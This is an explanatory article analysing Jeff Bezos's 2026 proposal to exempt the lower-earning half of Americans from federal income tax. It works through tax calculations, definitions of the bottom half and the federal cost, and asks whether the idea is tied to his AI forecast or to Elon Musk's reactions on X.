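# Jeff Bezos's proposal to end federal income tax for the lower-earning half of Americans, and its link to AI

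## What Bezos proposed in May 2026, and the taxes involved

On 20 May 2026, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told CNBC that the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax. That half pays about 3% of what the tax raises. In the same interview, he predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would make workers so productive that goods would become cheaper and employers would run short of staff. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, applauded at least part of the interview on X. Some news reports then combined the tax idea with the AI forecast, although Bezos had given different reasons for the tax cut, arguing that it would cost the government little and that the government wastes a great deal.

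### The interview

Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Bezos for *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning programme, at Blue Origin's rocket factory in Merritt Island, Florida. Bezos founded Blue Origin, a space company, and is also executive chairman of Amazon and co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company building design tools for engineers. CBS News, in *Jeff Bezos says bottom half of U.S. earners should pay no federal...*, reported his fortune as $279 billion, the fourth largest in the world. According to the transcript that CNBC (2026) released the same day, Sorkin began by asking Bezos what he made of newspaper headlines about billionaires and inequality.

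Bezos replied that the country was living through "a tale of two economies", with many people doing very well and many others struggling to pay for rent and groceries. He said politicians respond by picking a villain, which solves nothing, and that he would rather look for the root cause, as Amazon does when something goes wrong. When Sorkin asked whether he had a plan, Bezos offered "some places to start". His first example was a nurse in Queens, New York, who earns $75,000 a year and pays more than $12,000 of it in taxes. Since people talk about making the tax system more progressive, he said, they could begin by having the nurse pay nothing at all. He then turned to the bottom half of earners, who he said together pay "only 3 percent of the taxes". Later he added the example of an entry-level Amazon worker in Queens who makes $23 an hour, or about $52,000 a year, and who he said pays more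 than $10,000 in tax.

Bezos insisted that the tax should be zero. "I don't want to reduce it. I want to eliminate it," he said of the tax bill of people starting out in life. He compared the idea to free delivery at Amazon, which works because the charge is zero rather than 25 cents. The comparison is more about psychology than public finance, but it does distinguish his idea from ordinary tax cuts, which lower a rate or enlarge an allowance and leave most people still paying something.

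Sorkin said he did not know where the cut-off would lie, and Bezos did not supply one. InvestmentNews' *Bezos calls for zero income tax on bottom half of earners* (2026) put it at roughly $54,000 a year, which is the upper edge of the bottom half for 2023 according to the Tax Foundation, a research institute on tax policy. The nurse in his example earns well above that. Asked whether he would take the idea to Washington, Bezos said he was "certainly going to advocate for this", and spoke of having worked with every president since Bill Clinton. He named no bill and no ally in Congress, and The American Bazaar noted that he gave no details of how lawmakers might enact the change. He also did not mention an existing proposal with a similar aim, the Keep Your Pay Act from Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, which would free the first $75,000 of income from tax for couples who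 file a joint return.

He also did not offer a plan to pay for the exemption, beyond claiming that the money could be found. His posts on X, on the day of the interview and afterwards, repeated the idea without adding to it. In one, which Townhall reproduced, he wrote that the sum was small for the government "but very meaningful to people in this group". In another, which ThePrint's *Billionaire Jeff Bezos says 'stop taxing the poor'* (2026) quoted, he argued that the best way to put money in someone's pocket is not to take it out in the first place.

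### Which taxes he meant

Bezos spoke to Sorkin only of "taxes", never "income tax". News reports added that term with good reason, because the 3% figure is right for federal income tax but wrong for taxes in general. The economist Paul Krugman made this his first objection in *Bezos, Backlash and Zombies*, writing that the numbers are not "remotely right" on any other reading. Bezos's remark about sending money to Washington doesn't show which tax he meant, since Americans also pay a second large federal tax, which is the bigger one for most of them. Working out how much the proposal would change requires treating these taxes separately.

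Federal income tax is calculated from adjusted gross income (AGI), which is the wages, interest and other income a person reports on a tax return, after certain adjustments. Most filers subtract the standard deduction, a fixed amount, from their AGI to get their taxable income. The law divides taxable income into layers, called brackets, and taxes each layer at a higher rate than the one below it.

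The example below is an unmarried worker with no children whose only income is $40,000 in wages. The amounts are round numbers close to the 2026 figures for a single filer.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages (here the same as AGI) | $40,000 |
| Less the standard deduction | $16,000 |
| Taxable income | $24,000 |
| 10% of the first $12,000 | $1,200 |
| 12% of the other $12,000 | $1,440 |
| **Federal income tax** | **$2,640** |
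| Payroll tax: 7.65% of the whole $40,000 | $3,060 |

The worker's average tax rate is the tax divided by income, which is $2,640 out of $40,000, or 6.6%. The marginal tax rate is the share of one more dollar of income that goes to tax, which here is 12%. A higher bracket's rate applies only to the dollars inside that bracket, but people often confuse the two rates and fear that moving into a higher bracket will raise the tax on everything they earn. Federal income tax is progressive, meaning that its average rate rises with income. CBS News, using Tax Foundation data for 2023, gave an average rate of 3.7% for the bottom half of taxpayers and 26.3% for the top 1%.

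Tax credits are subtracted last, from the tax itself rather than from income. If the worker in the table qualified for an ordinary credit of $3,000, it would reduce the $2,640 tax to zero but no further. A refundable credit would also pay the worker the remaining $360 in cash. Someone with a low wage and a large refundable credit can therefore have a negative income tax bill, meaning the government pays the household.

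Payroll tax funds Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, health insurance mainly for people over 65. Unlike income tax, it has no standard deduction. It takes 7.65% of an employee's wages from the first dollar, and the employer pays a matching amount. For the worker in the table, payroll tax is the larger of the two federal taxes, as is usually the case. 2paragraphs' *Jeff Bezos Reacts to Robert Reich, Says Tax Rate "Should Be Zero"* (2026) quotes a passage in which Krugman put the share of Americans who pay more in payroll tax than in income tax at about 80%. Most states also charge an income tax, and New York City adds another.

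An exemption from federal income tax would save this worker $2,640 a year and leave the $3,060 in place. An exemption from taxes "at all" would be worth more than twice as much, but would reduce the money that pays for pensions. The narrower reading fits Bezos's 3% figure better than it fits his example of the nurse. Preston Fore (2026) observed in *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero income tax* that Bezos had not explained how he arrived at $12,000, and that American workers generally also owe Social Security, Medicare and often state tax. The two figures Bezos relied on most, the 3% and the nurse's bill, therefore seem to cover different sets of taxes.

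### The argument

Bezos did not lay his case out in order. Put together from the different parts of the interview, it runs like this:

1. The bottom half of earners pays only 3% of the tax.
2. The government could find that sum by cutting waste.
3. The money would matter a great deal to a worker who is struggling.
4. Taxing the rich more would not help that worker.

Therefore the bottom half should pay nothing.

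The first premise is correct if "the tax" means federal income tax. Fore, drawing on the Tax Foundation's analysis of official returns, reported that in 2023 the bottom half received about 12% of all adjusted gross income and paid 3% of federal income tax, while the top 1% received nearly 21% and paid roughly 38%. Bezos rounded the 38% up to 40% and called it a share of "all the tax revenue", but it is a share of federal income tax only.

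Bezos supported the second premise with an assertion and one example. He said a competent chief financial officer from Amazon "could find 3 percent in the federal budget on a Tuesday afternoon". Three percent of the federal budget is much more than 3% of federal income tax, so he claimed more savings than his argument needed. His example was New York City's schools, which he said spend $44,000 a student, three times as much as Miami or Houston, with no better results. Even if he is right, the schools' money comes mostly from the city and the state, and money the city saves does not go to the federal Treasury. The same problem arose a week later, when Bezos used X to welcome a proposal by Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, for a city Commission on Government Efficiency. Bezos suggested that such savings could help to "zero out taxes on the bottom half", The American Bazaar reported. The savings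 could perhaps lower New York's own taxes, but they could not pay for a federal exemption.

The existence of waste also does not show that cutting income tax for the bottom half should come first, because a government can use the money it saves to shrink its deficit or pay for something else. Sorkin raised this problem twice, once when he mentioned the national debt and once when he said that governments already have a big budget gap. Bezos replied that the country has a spending problem and not a revenue problem, which restates the premise more than it defends it.

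The moral case rests on the third premise. Bezos said an extra $1,000 a month could help the nurse with rent or groceries. He described how his father came alone from Cuba at 16, speaking no English, and how his mother had him at 17 while still in high school. People who are struggling now should have the same chance to bring themselves up, he said, and one of them, or one of their children, might be the next Steve Jobs. But the third premise is in tension with the first, because the less the exemption costs the government, the less it can be worth to the average household that receives it. Fore put the average federal income tax of a household in the bottom half at about $913 a year, which is less than the nurse supposedly pays in a month. He added that once refundable credits are counted, the bottom 40% of taxpayers already pay effectively no federal income tax on average. Much of the gain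 would therefore go to people just below the middle, and relatively little to those at the very bottom, who presumably have the most trouble paying rent.

Unlike the others, the fourth premise is an objection to a rival policy, raising taxes on the rich. "You could double the taxes I pay," Bezos told Sorkin, and it would not help "that teacher in Queens" (he had earlier used a nurse as his example). A tax on Bezos does not by itself put money in anyone else's pocket, but a government can spend the revenue on teachers' pay or use it to replace the tax the nurse no longer pays. Mamdani had something like this in mind when he answered on X that he knew "a few teachers in Queens who would beg to differ". Sorkin had already asked whether people like Bezos should pay more to cover the missing 3%, and Bezos had called that "a perfectly valid policy debate". So by Bezos's own account, the exemption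 does not depend on the fourth premise. Someone who thinks he is wrong about taxing the rich can still favour the exemption, and may find it easier to pay for.

### Where AI came in

Bezos did not mention AI in any of his four premises, and he had stated them all before he and Sorkin discussed it. AI came up briefly at the end of their exchange on tax, when Bezos spoke of optimism and Sorkin said that some people were very fearful about AI. Bezos called those people "dead wrong", and Sorkin postponed the topic. They talked about President Trump, charity, the *Washington Post* (which Bezos owns) and data centres in space before Bezos returned to AI. He forecast a labour shortage, where others forecast mass unemployment, and falling prices for things such as food and house-building, provided that governments do not regulate the technology too early.

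The forecast and the tax idea came up together once, when Sorkin mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, had talked about the possible need for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Bezos answered that instead of such a payment the country could "stop taxing nurses who make $75,000 a year". Sorkin did not follow up and asked about Prometheus. Bezos was offering the tax cut as a substitute for a policy that other people have proposed because of AI. He did not say that AI makes the cut affordable or necessary.

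Bezos could have argued, in keeping with his optimism, that AI would make the economy much larger, so other taxes would bring in more and losing the 3% would matter less to the government. He could also have argued that AI threatened wages, so low earners would need the relief more. But that would have contradicted his expectation that workers will be scarce and goods cheap, since a nurse in that economy would need less help with her groceries. He made neither argument, so the case for the exemption would be no weaker if his forecast failed completely.

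Press coverage could easily give readers the impression that Bezos linked his tax proposal to AI. People Matters' *Jeff Bezos calls for zero income tax on lower earners* put his comparison of AI to a bulldozer handed to someone digging with a shovel directly under its headline on tax. The article then opened by saying that his call for zero tax had reignited debate about inequality and "the future economic impact of artificial intelligence". The headline, the line beneath it and the first sentence, which are the parts that most people read, together connect the two subjects. Further down, the article treats them as separate topics, and it never claims that Bezos derived one from the other. Other outlets kept the subjects apart. The Nightly's *Bezos defends billionaires, hypes AI, talks taxes and praises Trump* listed them separately, and CBS News reported the tax proposal without mentioning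 AI.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. They can innocently be confused because Bezos made both on the same morning, and both respond to the complaint that ordinary people cannot afford to live, one through lower prices and the other through higher take-home pay.

### What Musk applauded

According to reports, Musk posted two very short responses on X, though the reports differ about one of them. His part in the story is smaller and less certain than the headlines suggest.

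Musk's comment "True" was about Bezos's view of companies and charity, not income tax. Bezos had told Sorkin that his for-profit companies, if he does his job right, will do far more good for society than his charitable giving. Moneywise's *Jeff Bezos says society benefits more when his companies do well* reported that Musk reposted that part of the interview and added the single word. The American Bazaar gave the same account, and Semafor's *How will the tech barons be remembered* wrote that Musk "quickly agreed" with Bezos on companies and charity.

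Musk's other response was "Bravo". ThePrint wrote that he "appeared to endorse" the tax proposal when he reposted Bezos's comments with that word. People Matters quoted it as "Bravo Jeff Bezos!" but was inconsistent about what he meant. Its headline says Musk supported zero income tax for lower earners, while the article places the praise after Bezos's defence of business and describes it as agreement "on the value of for-profit companies". The article stresses how odd this agreement was, since Musk had recently been in court attacking OpenAI for turning from a non-profit into a commercial company.

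These reports do not settle which of Bezos's remarks Musk was praising. He may well have meant the tax idea, but only one cautiously worded report and one headline, which its own article does not support, suggest that he did. Three consistent reports say he was agreeing with Bezos about companies and charity. Even if he meant the tax idea, he offered only a word of praise. None of the reports says he gave a reason for the exemption, named an income limit or connected it with AI.

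## "The bottom half": who counts, and whether the nurse in Queens does

Bezos has not given an income limit, so who would be exempt depends on how "the bottom half" is defined. It could mean half of tax returns, families or individual workers, and income could be defined broadly or narrowly. Bezos's main example, a single nurse earning $75,000, is in the top half on all of these measures. His other example, an entry-level Amazon worker, is close to the middle, and just below it on most measures.

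### Returns, families and workers

The 3% figure and the income line of about $54,000 quoted in most news reports both come from tax returns. York and Kraschel's *Summary of the Latest Federal Income Tax Data, Tax Year 2023* uses Internal Revenue Service (IRS) data that rank 153.1 million returns by adjusted gross income (AGI). The bottom half consists of the 76.5 million returns with an AGI below $53,801. Bezos relied on the 3% figure, so he presumably meant this group.

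Fore described 76 million tax returns as households, but a household can file more than one return. A married couple usually files one return for two people, while three flatmates at the same address file three. Many people with very low incomes don't file, so they don't appear in either half.

AGI is also a narrow measure of income. York and Kraschel's list of what it omits includes most government benefits, employer health insurance and the interest on municipal bonds (loans to states and cities). It also leaves out most of what employees pay into a traditional workplace retirement plan. The nurse could fall below the line by putting $21,200 of her salary into such a plan, though someone struggling with rent can hardly afford to do that.

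The only figure here for individual workers comes second-hand from a personal blog. *How Income Tax Brackets Work* (canyonwalker, 2025) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics median of $59,228 for 2024. That is $1,139 a week over 52 weeks, matching the bureau's figure for full-time employees early that year. The median would be lower if part-time workers were included.

| What is ranked | Middle of the ranking | Nurse, $75,000 | Amazon worker, $52,000 |
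|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, by AGI (2023) | $53,801 | Above | Below |
| Families, by cash income adjusted for size (2024) | About $54,100 for one person | Above | Roughly on the line |
| Full-time workers, by earnings (2024) | $59,228 | Above | Below |

These lines are two or three years old, and incomes have risen since. But the AGI line would have had to rise by 39% between 2023 and 2026 to reach the nurse's income, and the Tax Foundation's economic model suggests that it hasn't. The model puts the 60th percentile of tax filers in 2026 at $73,905, so her income is higher than that of slightly more than 60% of them.

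### Where the $75,567 figure comes from

A January 2025 summary, *Federal Taxes, Especially Individual Income Taxes, Are Highly Progressive*, puts the cutoff much higher, giving the cash income of the bottom 50% as "$0 to $75,567". On that figure, the nurse would be in the bottom half, $567 below the cutoff.

The summary cites the Treasury Department's *Distribution of Families, Cash Income, and Federal Taxes under 2024 Current Law*, where the number is $76,567. Someone evidently miscopied a digit. More seriously, the summary omits the note under the Treasury's table that the figure is for a family of two.

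The Treasury adjusts for family size because two people who live together need more than one person does, but not twice as much. It divides each family's cash income by the square root of the number of people in it and ranks families by the result. The middle of the ranking is $76,567 for a family of two. Dividing that by √2 gives about $54,100 for someone living alone, and multiplying the one-person figure by the square root of family size gives about $93,800 for three people and $108,300 for four.

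So the line for a single person is about $54,100, almost the same as the IRS one. This is partly a coincidence, since the Treasury counts far more as cash income, including government benefits, tax-exempt interest, employer health insurance and the employer's share of payroll tax. The Treasury's analysis also covers 189 million families, many of whom file no return.

Under the wider definition, the nurse is further from the bottom half. Counting her employer's payroll tax brings her cash income to about $80,740, before any health insurance. By the Treasury's formula, a family of two would need about $114,200 to be as well off, which puts her in the seventh decile of families, counting from the bottom. If her insurance is worth more than about $5,500 a year, she is in the eighth.

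The Amazon worker's cash income is about $55,980 on the same basis, plus the health insurance that Bezos said starts on the first day. The cash income is slightly over the 2024 line, but the line has presumably risen since, so it is hard to say which side this worker is on.

Bezos's proposal therefore conflicts with his main example, because the nurse earns too much to be in the bottom half and would get nothing. To include her, the limit would have to be at least $75,000. About 60% of filers would then qualify, and the government would give up more than the 3% he mentioned. He may not have checked whether she was in the bottom half. But he came back to nurses earning $75,000 when Sorkin raised universal basic income, so he clearly wants them to benefit.

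### The nurse's tax bill

Calculating the nurse's taxes line by line narrows down which ones Bezos's $12,000 could cover. The calculation assumes that she is unmarried, has no children, lives in Queens, has no income except her wages, takes the standard deduction and puts nothing into a retirement plan.

The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets the tax brackets and standard deduction for 2026. The deduction for a single filer is $16,100, so her taxable income is $58,900. She owes 10% of the first $12,400 ($1,240), 12% of the next $38,000 ($4,560), and 22% of the last $8,500 ($1,870). Her federal income tax is $7,670, an average rate of about 10%.

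The nurse pays 7.65% payroll tax on her full $75,000, or about $5,740. The Social Security part applies only to wages up to $184,500 (McCullough, 2026, *Elon Musk's Social Security taxes are capped by tax rules*), so neither she nor the Amazon worker earns enough to benefit from the cap.

The New York State Tax Department's *New York State Withholding Tax Tables and Methods* (2026) shows how much state tax employers withhold from each paycheck, using rates that the state cut this year. At the upper end of the weekly table, a single worker has about 5.4 cents withheld from each extra dollar. If that rate on extra pay holds up to $75,000 a year, the nurse owes the state about $3,500. New York City residents also pay a city income tax. *New York Tax Brackets 2026*, from ustax.tools, lists the city rates as 3.078% on the first $12,000, rising in steps to 3.876% above $50,000. After the state's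 $8,000 standard deduction, which also applies to the city tax, she owes the city about $2,500. Both amounts are estimates and leave out small credits.

| Tax, 2026 | Nurse, $75,000 | Amazon worker, $52,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $7,670 | $4,060 |
| Payroll tax (employee's share) | $5,740 | $3,980 |
| New York State income tax | about $3,500 | about $2,200 |
| New York City income tax | about $2,500 | about $1,600 |
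| **Total** | **about $19,400** | **about $11,800** |
| Bezos's figure | more than $12,000 | more than $10,000 |

Two combinations of taxes come close to the "more than $12,000" that Bezos said the nurse pays. Her two federal taxes add up to about $13,400, and her federal, state and city income taxes to a little over $13,500. The federal pair seems likelier, given his remark about sending money to Washington. Federal income tax alone is too small. All four taxes total $19,400, which is literally "more than $12,000", but someone arguing that she pays too much would have had good reason to use the larger number.

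Some reports nonetheless treated the whole $12,000 as income tax. The Star-Telegram's *Jeff Bezos, Grant Cardone call for an end to federal taxes* (2026) opened by stating that such a nurse pays more than $12,000 "in federal income taxes", over one and a half times what she actually owes. The headline on Fore's article put her savings at $12,000 a year.

The salary is questionable too. Reason (2026) pointed out that this nurse is "an imagined person" and that registered nurses in the New York City area earn about $96,000 on average. A single nurse on that salary would owe about $12,290 in federal income tax alone. Bezos's tax figure would therefore be about right for an average New York nurse if he meant only federal income tax, but it doesn't match the salary he gave. Nothing in the interview shows that he mixed up two sets of numbers, and the match may be a coincidence.

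If Congress exempted the nurse on $75,000, she would save $7,670 a year, or about $640 a month, less than the $1,000 Bezos spoke of. The exemption would cut her total tax bill by about 40%. She would still pay about $11,700 a year, nearly as much as the amount he complained about.

### The Amazon worker

Bezos's other example fits the proposal better, although its figures are also imprecise. A full-time year of 2,080 hours at $23 an hour comes to $47,840, so the worker would need either two to three hours of overtime a week or a bonus to reach the $52,000 Bezos gave.

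On $52,000, the Amazon worker's federal income and payroll taxes come to about $8,000, and federal, state and city income taxes to slightly less, so both totals fall short of the $10,000 Bezos gave. Adding state tax to the two federal taxes brings the bill to about $10,200, and city tax raises it to $11,800. On $47,840, the bill reaches $10,000 only if all four taxes are counted, which total about $10,600. Bezos's figure for the Amazon worker therefore has to include state tax and probably city tax, while his figure for the nurse makes sense only if he left some taxes out.

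The two figures are also too close together. The nurse earns $23,000 more than the Amazon worker, yet by Bezos's numbers she pays only about $2,000 more in tax. Their federal income tax alone differs by $3,610, and all four taxes together differ by about $7,600. Bezos could have made a consistent comparison that better served his purposes by saying that the nurse pays more than $19,000 and the Amazon worker more than $11,000. But that would have drawn attention to how much of the money goes to the state, the city and Social Security, in taxes that a federal income tax exemption would leave in place.

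For the Amazon worker the exemption would be worth $4,060, about a third of the total bill. This is far more than $913, the average tax on returns in the bottom half, because the worker is near the top of the group and has no children. The Star-Telegram underestimated the gain for such people. It multiplied $54,000 by 3.7%, the average rate for the whole bottom half, and concluded that a household at the upper edge would save about $2,000. But people at the edge pay a higher rate than the group as a whole, and a single worker on $54,000 owes about $4,300.

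### Families, retirees and students

Both workers so far have been single and childless. Having a spouse or children can greatly change a worker's tax bill, even at the same wages, and sometimes changes which half of the ranking the worker falls in. The table below applies the 2023 cutoff of $53,801 to every return, whether one person or a couple files it. Bezos did not say whether he would do the same.

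| Household | AGI | Bottom half by AGI? | Federal income tax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, single | $75,000 | No | $7,670 |
| Nurse, husband has no income | $75,000 | No | $4,640 |
| Nurse, unmarried, two young children | $75,000 | No | about $1,350 |
| Married couple earning $30,000 each | $60,000 | No | $2,840 |
| Amazon worker, single | $52,000 | Yes | $4,060 |
| Amazon worker, unmarried, two young children | $52,000 | Yes | about −$2,800 |
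| Retiree aged 62, living on interest | $50,000 | Yes | $3,820 |
| Student whom parents claim as a dependent | $20,000 | Not ranked | $390 |

If the nurse has a husband with no income, their joint return shows the same $75,000 and stays above the line. A larger standard deduction and wider brackets reduce their tax by about $3,000. This case, with two people in the family, is the only one in which she is close to the line on the Treasury's measure. The couple's cash income is $80,740 plus any health insurance, and the line is $76,567.

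If the nurse marries the Amazon worker instead, their joint income would be $127,000. With an exemption for incomes below $53,801, the nurse would pay $7,670 and the Amazon worker nothing if they stayed unmarried. Married and filing jointly, they would pay $10,880, or $3,210 more a year. Unless Congress closed off the option, they could avoid the increase by filing separately, because the Amazon worker's return would show only $52,000.

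Excluding the couple earning $30,000 each is harder to defend. Each earns much less than the single Amazon worker, but their joint AGI puts them in the top half, so they would get no exemption. The Treasury's method would probably put them in the bottom half, because it accounts for two people living on the money. A higher limit for joint returns would solve the problem, but the exempt group would then no longer be the bottom half of returns, and the 3% figure would no longer be its share of income tax.

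Children affect the tax bill even more. An unmarried parent who qualifies as a "head of household" gets a standard deduction of $24,150, and the child tax credit takes off up to $2,200 for each child. For a nurse with two young children, these reduce the federal income tax to about $1,350. She is still in the top half by AGI, but the Treasury's dividing line for three people is about $93,800, which puts her in the bottom half by its measure unless her health insurance is worth more than about $13,000.

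The Amazon worker with two children is in the bottom half but already owes no federal income tax. The child tax credit cancels the bill and pays out about $1,400 in cash. The earned income credit, a refundable credit for people with low and moderate wages, adds about the same amount. Because this parent already receives about $2,800 from the IRS, an exemption would bring no gain. York and Kraschel list the tax as zero because they leave out the part of a credit that the government pays in cash. The parent does still pay $3,980 in payroll tax, which Bezos's idea would not change.

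A retiree can have a low AGI and a great deal of money. A 62-year-old with $1.25 million in savings earning 4% would receive $50,000 a year in interest, which is below the line, and the exemption would save this retiree $3,820. That is nearly as much as the single Amazon worker would save, though the retiree owes no payroll tax on the interest and could pay the rent for decades out of savings. Another retiree with $2 million in municipal bonds at the same rate would receive $80,000 a year and report an AGI of zero. The exemption would save the second retiree nothing, because federal income tax does not apply to that interest. The Treasury counts the interest as income and would put this retiree in the top half. Business and investment losses can also lower AGI, which is partly why Bezos paid no federal income tax in 2007 and 2011.

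An exemption based on tax returns rather than family income could benefit students from high-income families. A student who earns $20,000 from part-time work and whose parents claim her as a dependent owes $390 in federal income tax. The IRS ranking leaves out dependents' returns, so she is in neither half. The Treasury would normally count her with her parents. If they earn $300,000, her family is in the top tenth, but an exemption based only on the AGI on her own return would still cancel her $390.

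## "Three percent": what the government would give up

Cancelling the bottom half's federal income tax would have cost the government about $70 billion in 2023, and would cost perhaps $90 billion now. Bezos never gave a dollar figure, only 3%, which is the bottom half's share of individual income tax. The sum is a much smaller share of everything the government collects or spends, which helps his case.

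### What the figure measures

The total comes from multiplying the number of returns in the bottom half by the average tax on each, using York and Kraschel's exact figures for 2023:

76,538,222 returns × $913.41 ≈ $69.9 billion

All filers together paid $2,144 billion, so the bottom half's share was 3.26%.

Individual income tax brings in about half of federal revenue, and payroll taxes bring in more than a third. The bottom half's $69.9 billion in income tax is therefore only 1.6% of total revenue. Its members contribute more than that overall because they also pay payroll tax. They reported $1,873 billion of AGI in 2023. If only half of that was wages, the employee share of payroll tax, at 7.65%, would have come to about $72 billion, slightly more than their income tax, and their employers would have paid the same amount.

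The 2023 returns are also getting old. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) shows income tax receipts rising from $2.18 trillion in fiscal 2023 to $2.66 trillion in fiscal 2025 (the government's fiscal year ends in September). The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows $2.37 trillion for the first ten months of fiscal 2026, a pace of roughly $2.8 trillion a year. If the bottom half still pays 3.26% of all income tax, it now pays about $90 billion a year.

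That may be slightly too high, since the bottom half's share of income tax has been shrinking for decades. It was about 7% in 1980, according to *Who Pays Income Taxes* from the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes. By 2001 it was 4.9%. The bottom half's share of income has also fallen, but more slowly, from 14.4% in 2001 to 12.3% in 2023. Congress presumably caused much of the difference by enlarging deductions and credits, which moved the tax share closer to the zero Bezos proposes.

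The table compares the cost with the main federal totals. Except for income tax, the 2023 totals come from the Congressional Budget Office and the 2026 totals come from the Treasury results in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The 2026 income tax figure is an estimate.

| Compared with | $70 billion in 2023 | About $90 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
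| Individual income tax | 3.3% of $2.14 trillion | 3.3% of about $2.8 trillion |
| All federal revenue | 1.6% of $4.44 trillion | 1.7% of $5.40 trillion |
| All federal spending | 1.1% of $6.14 trillion | 1.2% of $7.40 trillion |
| Deficit | 4.1% of $1.69 trillion | 4.5% of $1.99 trillion |

If Congress passed the exemption and cut nothing, it would have to borrow the money, and the deficit would grow by about 4.5%.

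### Credits that the government pays in cash

In the IRS figures, a household that gets cash back from a refundable credit counts as paying zero, because the government records that cash as spending. York and Kraschel warn that this overstates the tax burden on the bottom half.

For example, the single Amazon worker owes $4,060, and the one with two young children receives about $2,800. The IRS method counts the parent's tax as zero, so the two workers pay a combined $4,060. If the cash paid to the parent is included, their combined tax is about $1,260.

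The bottom half very likely received more in refundable credits in fiscal 2023 than it paid in income tax. The Congressional Budget Office lists $171 billion of these credits for that year, over twice what the bottom half paid. Some of that money helped with health insurance premiums, and some went to people in the top half. But the bottom half would have received more than it paid if only 41% of the money went to it, and most of these credits are meant for people on low or moderate incomes. York has said that the bottom 40% already pay effectively nothing on average. That average can include single workers who still owe tax, because parents' credits can offset their payments.

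So 3% overstates what the bottom half pays on balance, but it is about right as a measure of what the exemption would cost. The government would lose the single worker's $4,060, which is a new cost, and would keep paying the parent's $2,800, which it already pays. This assumes that Congress would cancel whatever people still owe after their credits. If "zero" meant that no money moved in either direction, the parent would lose $2,800 and the Treasury would probably gain money overall. Nothing Bezos said suggests that he wants this.

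### How many people would gain

Many people in the bottom half already owe no income tax. *Who Will Pay No Federal Individual Income Tax in 2025?*, from the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimates that 40% of households owed none that year. That is about 76 million "tax units", meaning the people who would share a tax return, whether or not they file one.

The Tax Policy Center's 76 million units and 40% cover everyone who owes nothing, at any income, which is a different group from the 76.5 million returns in the bottom half or York's bottom 40%. About 30% of the households that owe nothing have incomes of $75,000 or more, on a broad measure that includes government benefits and employer health insurance. Nearly 7% of the top tenth also owe nothing, because of things like business losses and municipal bond interest.

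In *Bankrolling the Nation*, the *Reason* article that called the nurse imaginary, Wolfe (2026) took the 40% of households that owe nothing as a sign that "We're already basically there". That would mean the exemption affects only another tenth of households. But more than a tenth would gain, because some of the households that already owe nothing are in the top half.

NTUF's *Who Doesn't Pay Taxes* reports that 49 million of the 160.6 million returns for 2023, or 30.5%, owed no income tax. This share is lower than the Tax Policy Center's 40% mainly because tens of millions of people with little income never file. About 70% of the 49 million returns had incomes of up to $50,000, so roughly 34 million returns in the bottom half already owed nothing. The other 42 million or so in the bottom half would have gained an average of about $1,650 each under the proposal.

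The 160.6 million returns seem to include those of dependants, such as students, whom the ranking by AGI leaves out. This total is about 7.5 million higher than York and Kraschel's. If all the extra returns showed low incomes and no tax owed, the number gaining would rise to about 50 million and the average gain would fall to $1,400. Either way, somewhat more than half of the bottom half would benefit, or about a quarter of all American households. Wolfe therefore overstated how close the country already is to Bezos's goal.

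An average gain of $1,400 to $1,650 a year is about $115 to $140 a month, not the $1,000 that Bezos described. The money would also go mostly to people without children. NTUF found that 61% of "head of household" returns, most of which come from single parents, already owed nothing, compared with 30% of returns from single filers.

Wolfe also objected that households already exempt from income tax still complain, reasonably in her view, about the cost of housing, healthcare and childcare. This is evidence against the idea that a zero tax bill would make life affordable. The exemption still helps those households, since they mostly have the lowest incomes and would be worse off if they also owed income tax.

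### Three percent of the budget

Bezos said an Amazon finance chief could find 3% of federal spending in an afternoon. In fiscal 2026, that was $222 billion. The exemption required 3% of individual income tax, or about $85 billion, so Bezos's figure was about two and a half times as large as necessary.

Others have since confused the two sums. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jeff Bezos Says Bottom 50% of Americans Should Pay No Tax* (2026) relayed a podcast host's claim that the bottom half contributes about 3% of the federal budget. This mistake overstates the exemption's cost. To pay for it, the government would need to cut spending by about 1.2%.

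Whether anyone could find even that in an afternoon depends on where the money goes. These are the Congressional Budget Office's figures for fiscal 2025, the latest full year in its review:

| Spending, fiscal 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 1,569 | 22% |
| Interest on the public debt | 1,028 | 15% |
| Medicare | 992 | 14% |
| Military | 868 | 12% |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | 668 | 10% |
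| Veterans | 377 | 5% |
| Refundable tax credits | 225 | 3% |
| Everything else | 1,283 | 18% |
| **Total** | **7,010** | **100%** |

The government can't cut most federal spending the way a company's finance chief can cancel a project or close an office. The law entitles people who meet the conditions to Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, and the government must pay whatever those benefits add up to unless Congress changes the rules. It also owes interest to its lenders. There may well be waste in the big programmes, for example in what Medicare pays hospitals, but removing it means changing rules or checking claims, which takes time.

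Someone who wanted quick savings would probably turn to "everything else", which includes farm support, disaster relief, schools, environmental protection and most of the civilian government. Saving $90 billion there would require a cut of about 7%. Saving 3% of the whole budget, or $210 billion that year, would require a cut of about 16%. Both cuts are possible, but it is hard to believe that a sixth of this spending is waste.

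Refundable credits alone make up 3% of the budget. Abolishing them could cover Bezos's 3%, but it would probably take more from low earners than the exemption would give them.

The federal accounts show one saving that Congress made almost as fast as Bezos imagined. In September 2025, the government recorded a $131 billion reduction in spending in a single entry, from changes to student loans in that year's budget law. That is more than the $90 billion the exemption would cost each year. But under federal accounting rules, the government books the effect on all future payments from existing loans at once, so it can't book the same saving again the following year. Part of the saving also comes from larger payments the government expects from borrowers, some of whom are presumably in the lower-earning half.

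### What happened when the government looked for waste

In the first months of 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which tried to do roughly what Bezos had in mind by cutting staff, contracts and grants across the government. The Congressional Budget Office's review doesn't list DOGE's savings separately, but it shows that total spending rose by $275 billion in fiscal 2025. Part of that increase arose because a weekend had moved certain payments out of fiscal 2024. Without that shift, spending would have risen by $203 billion.

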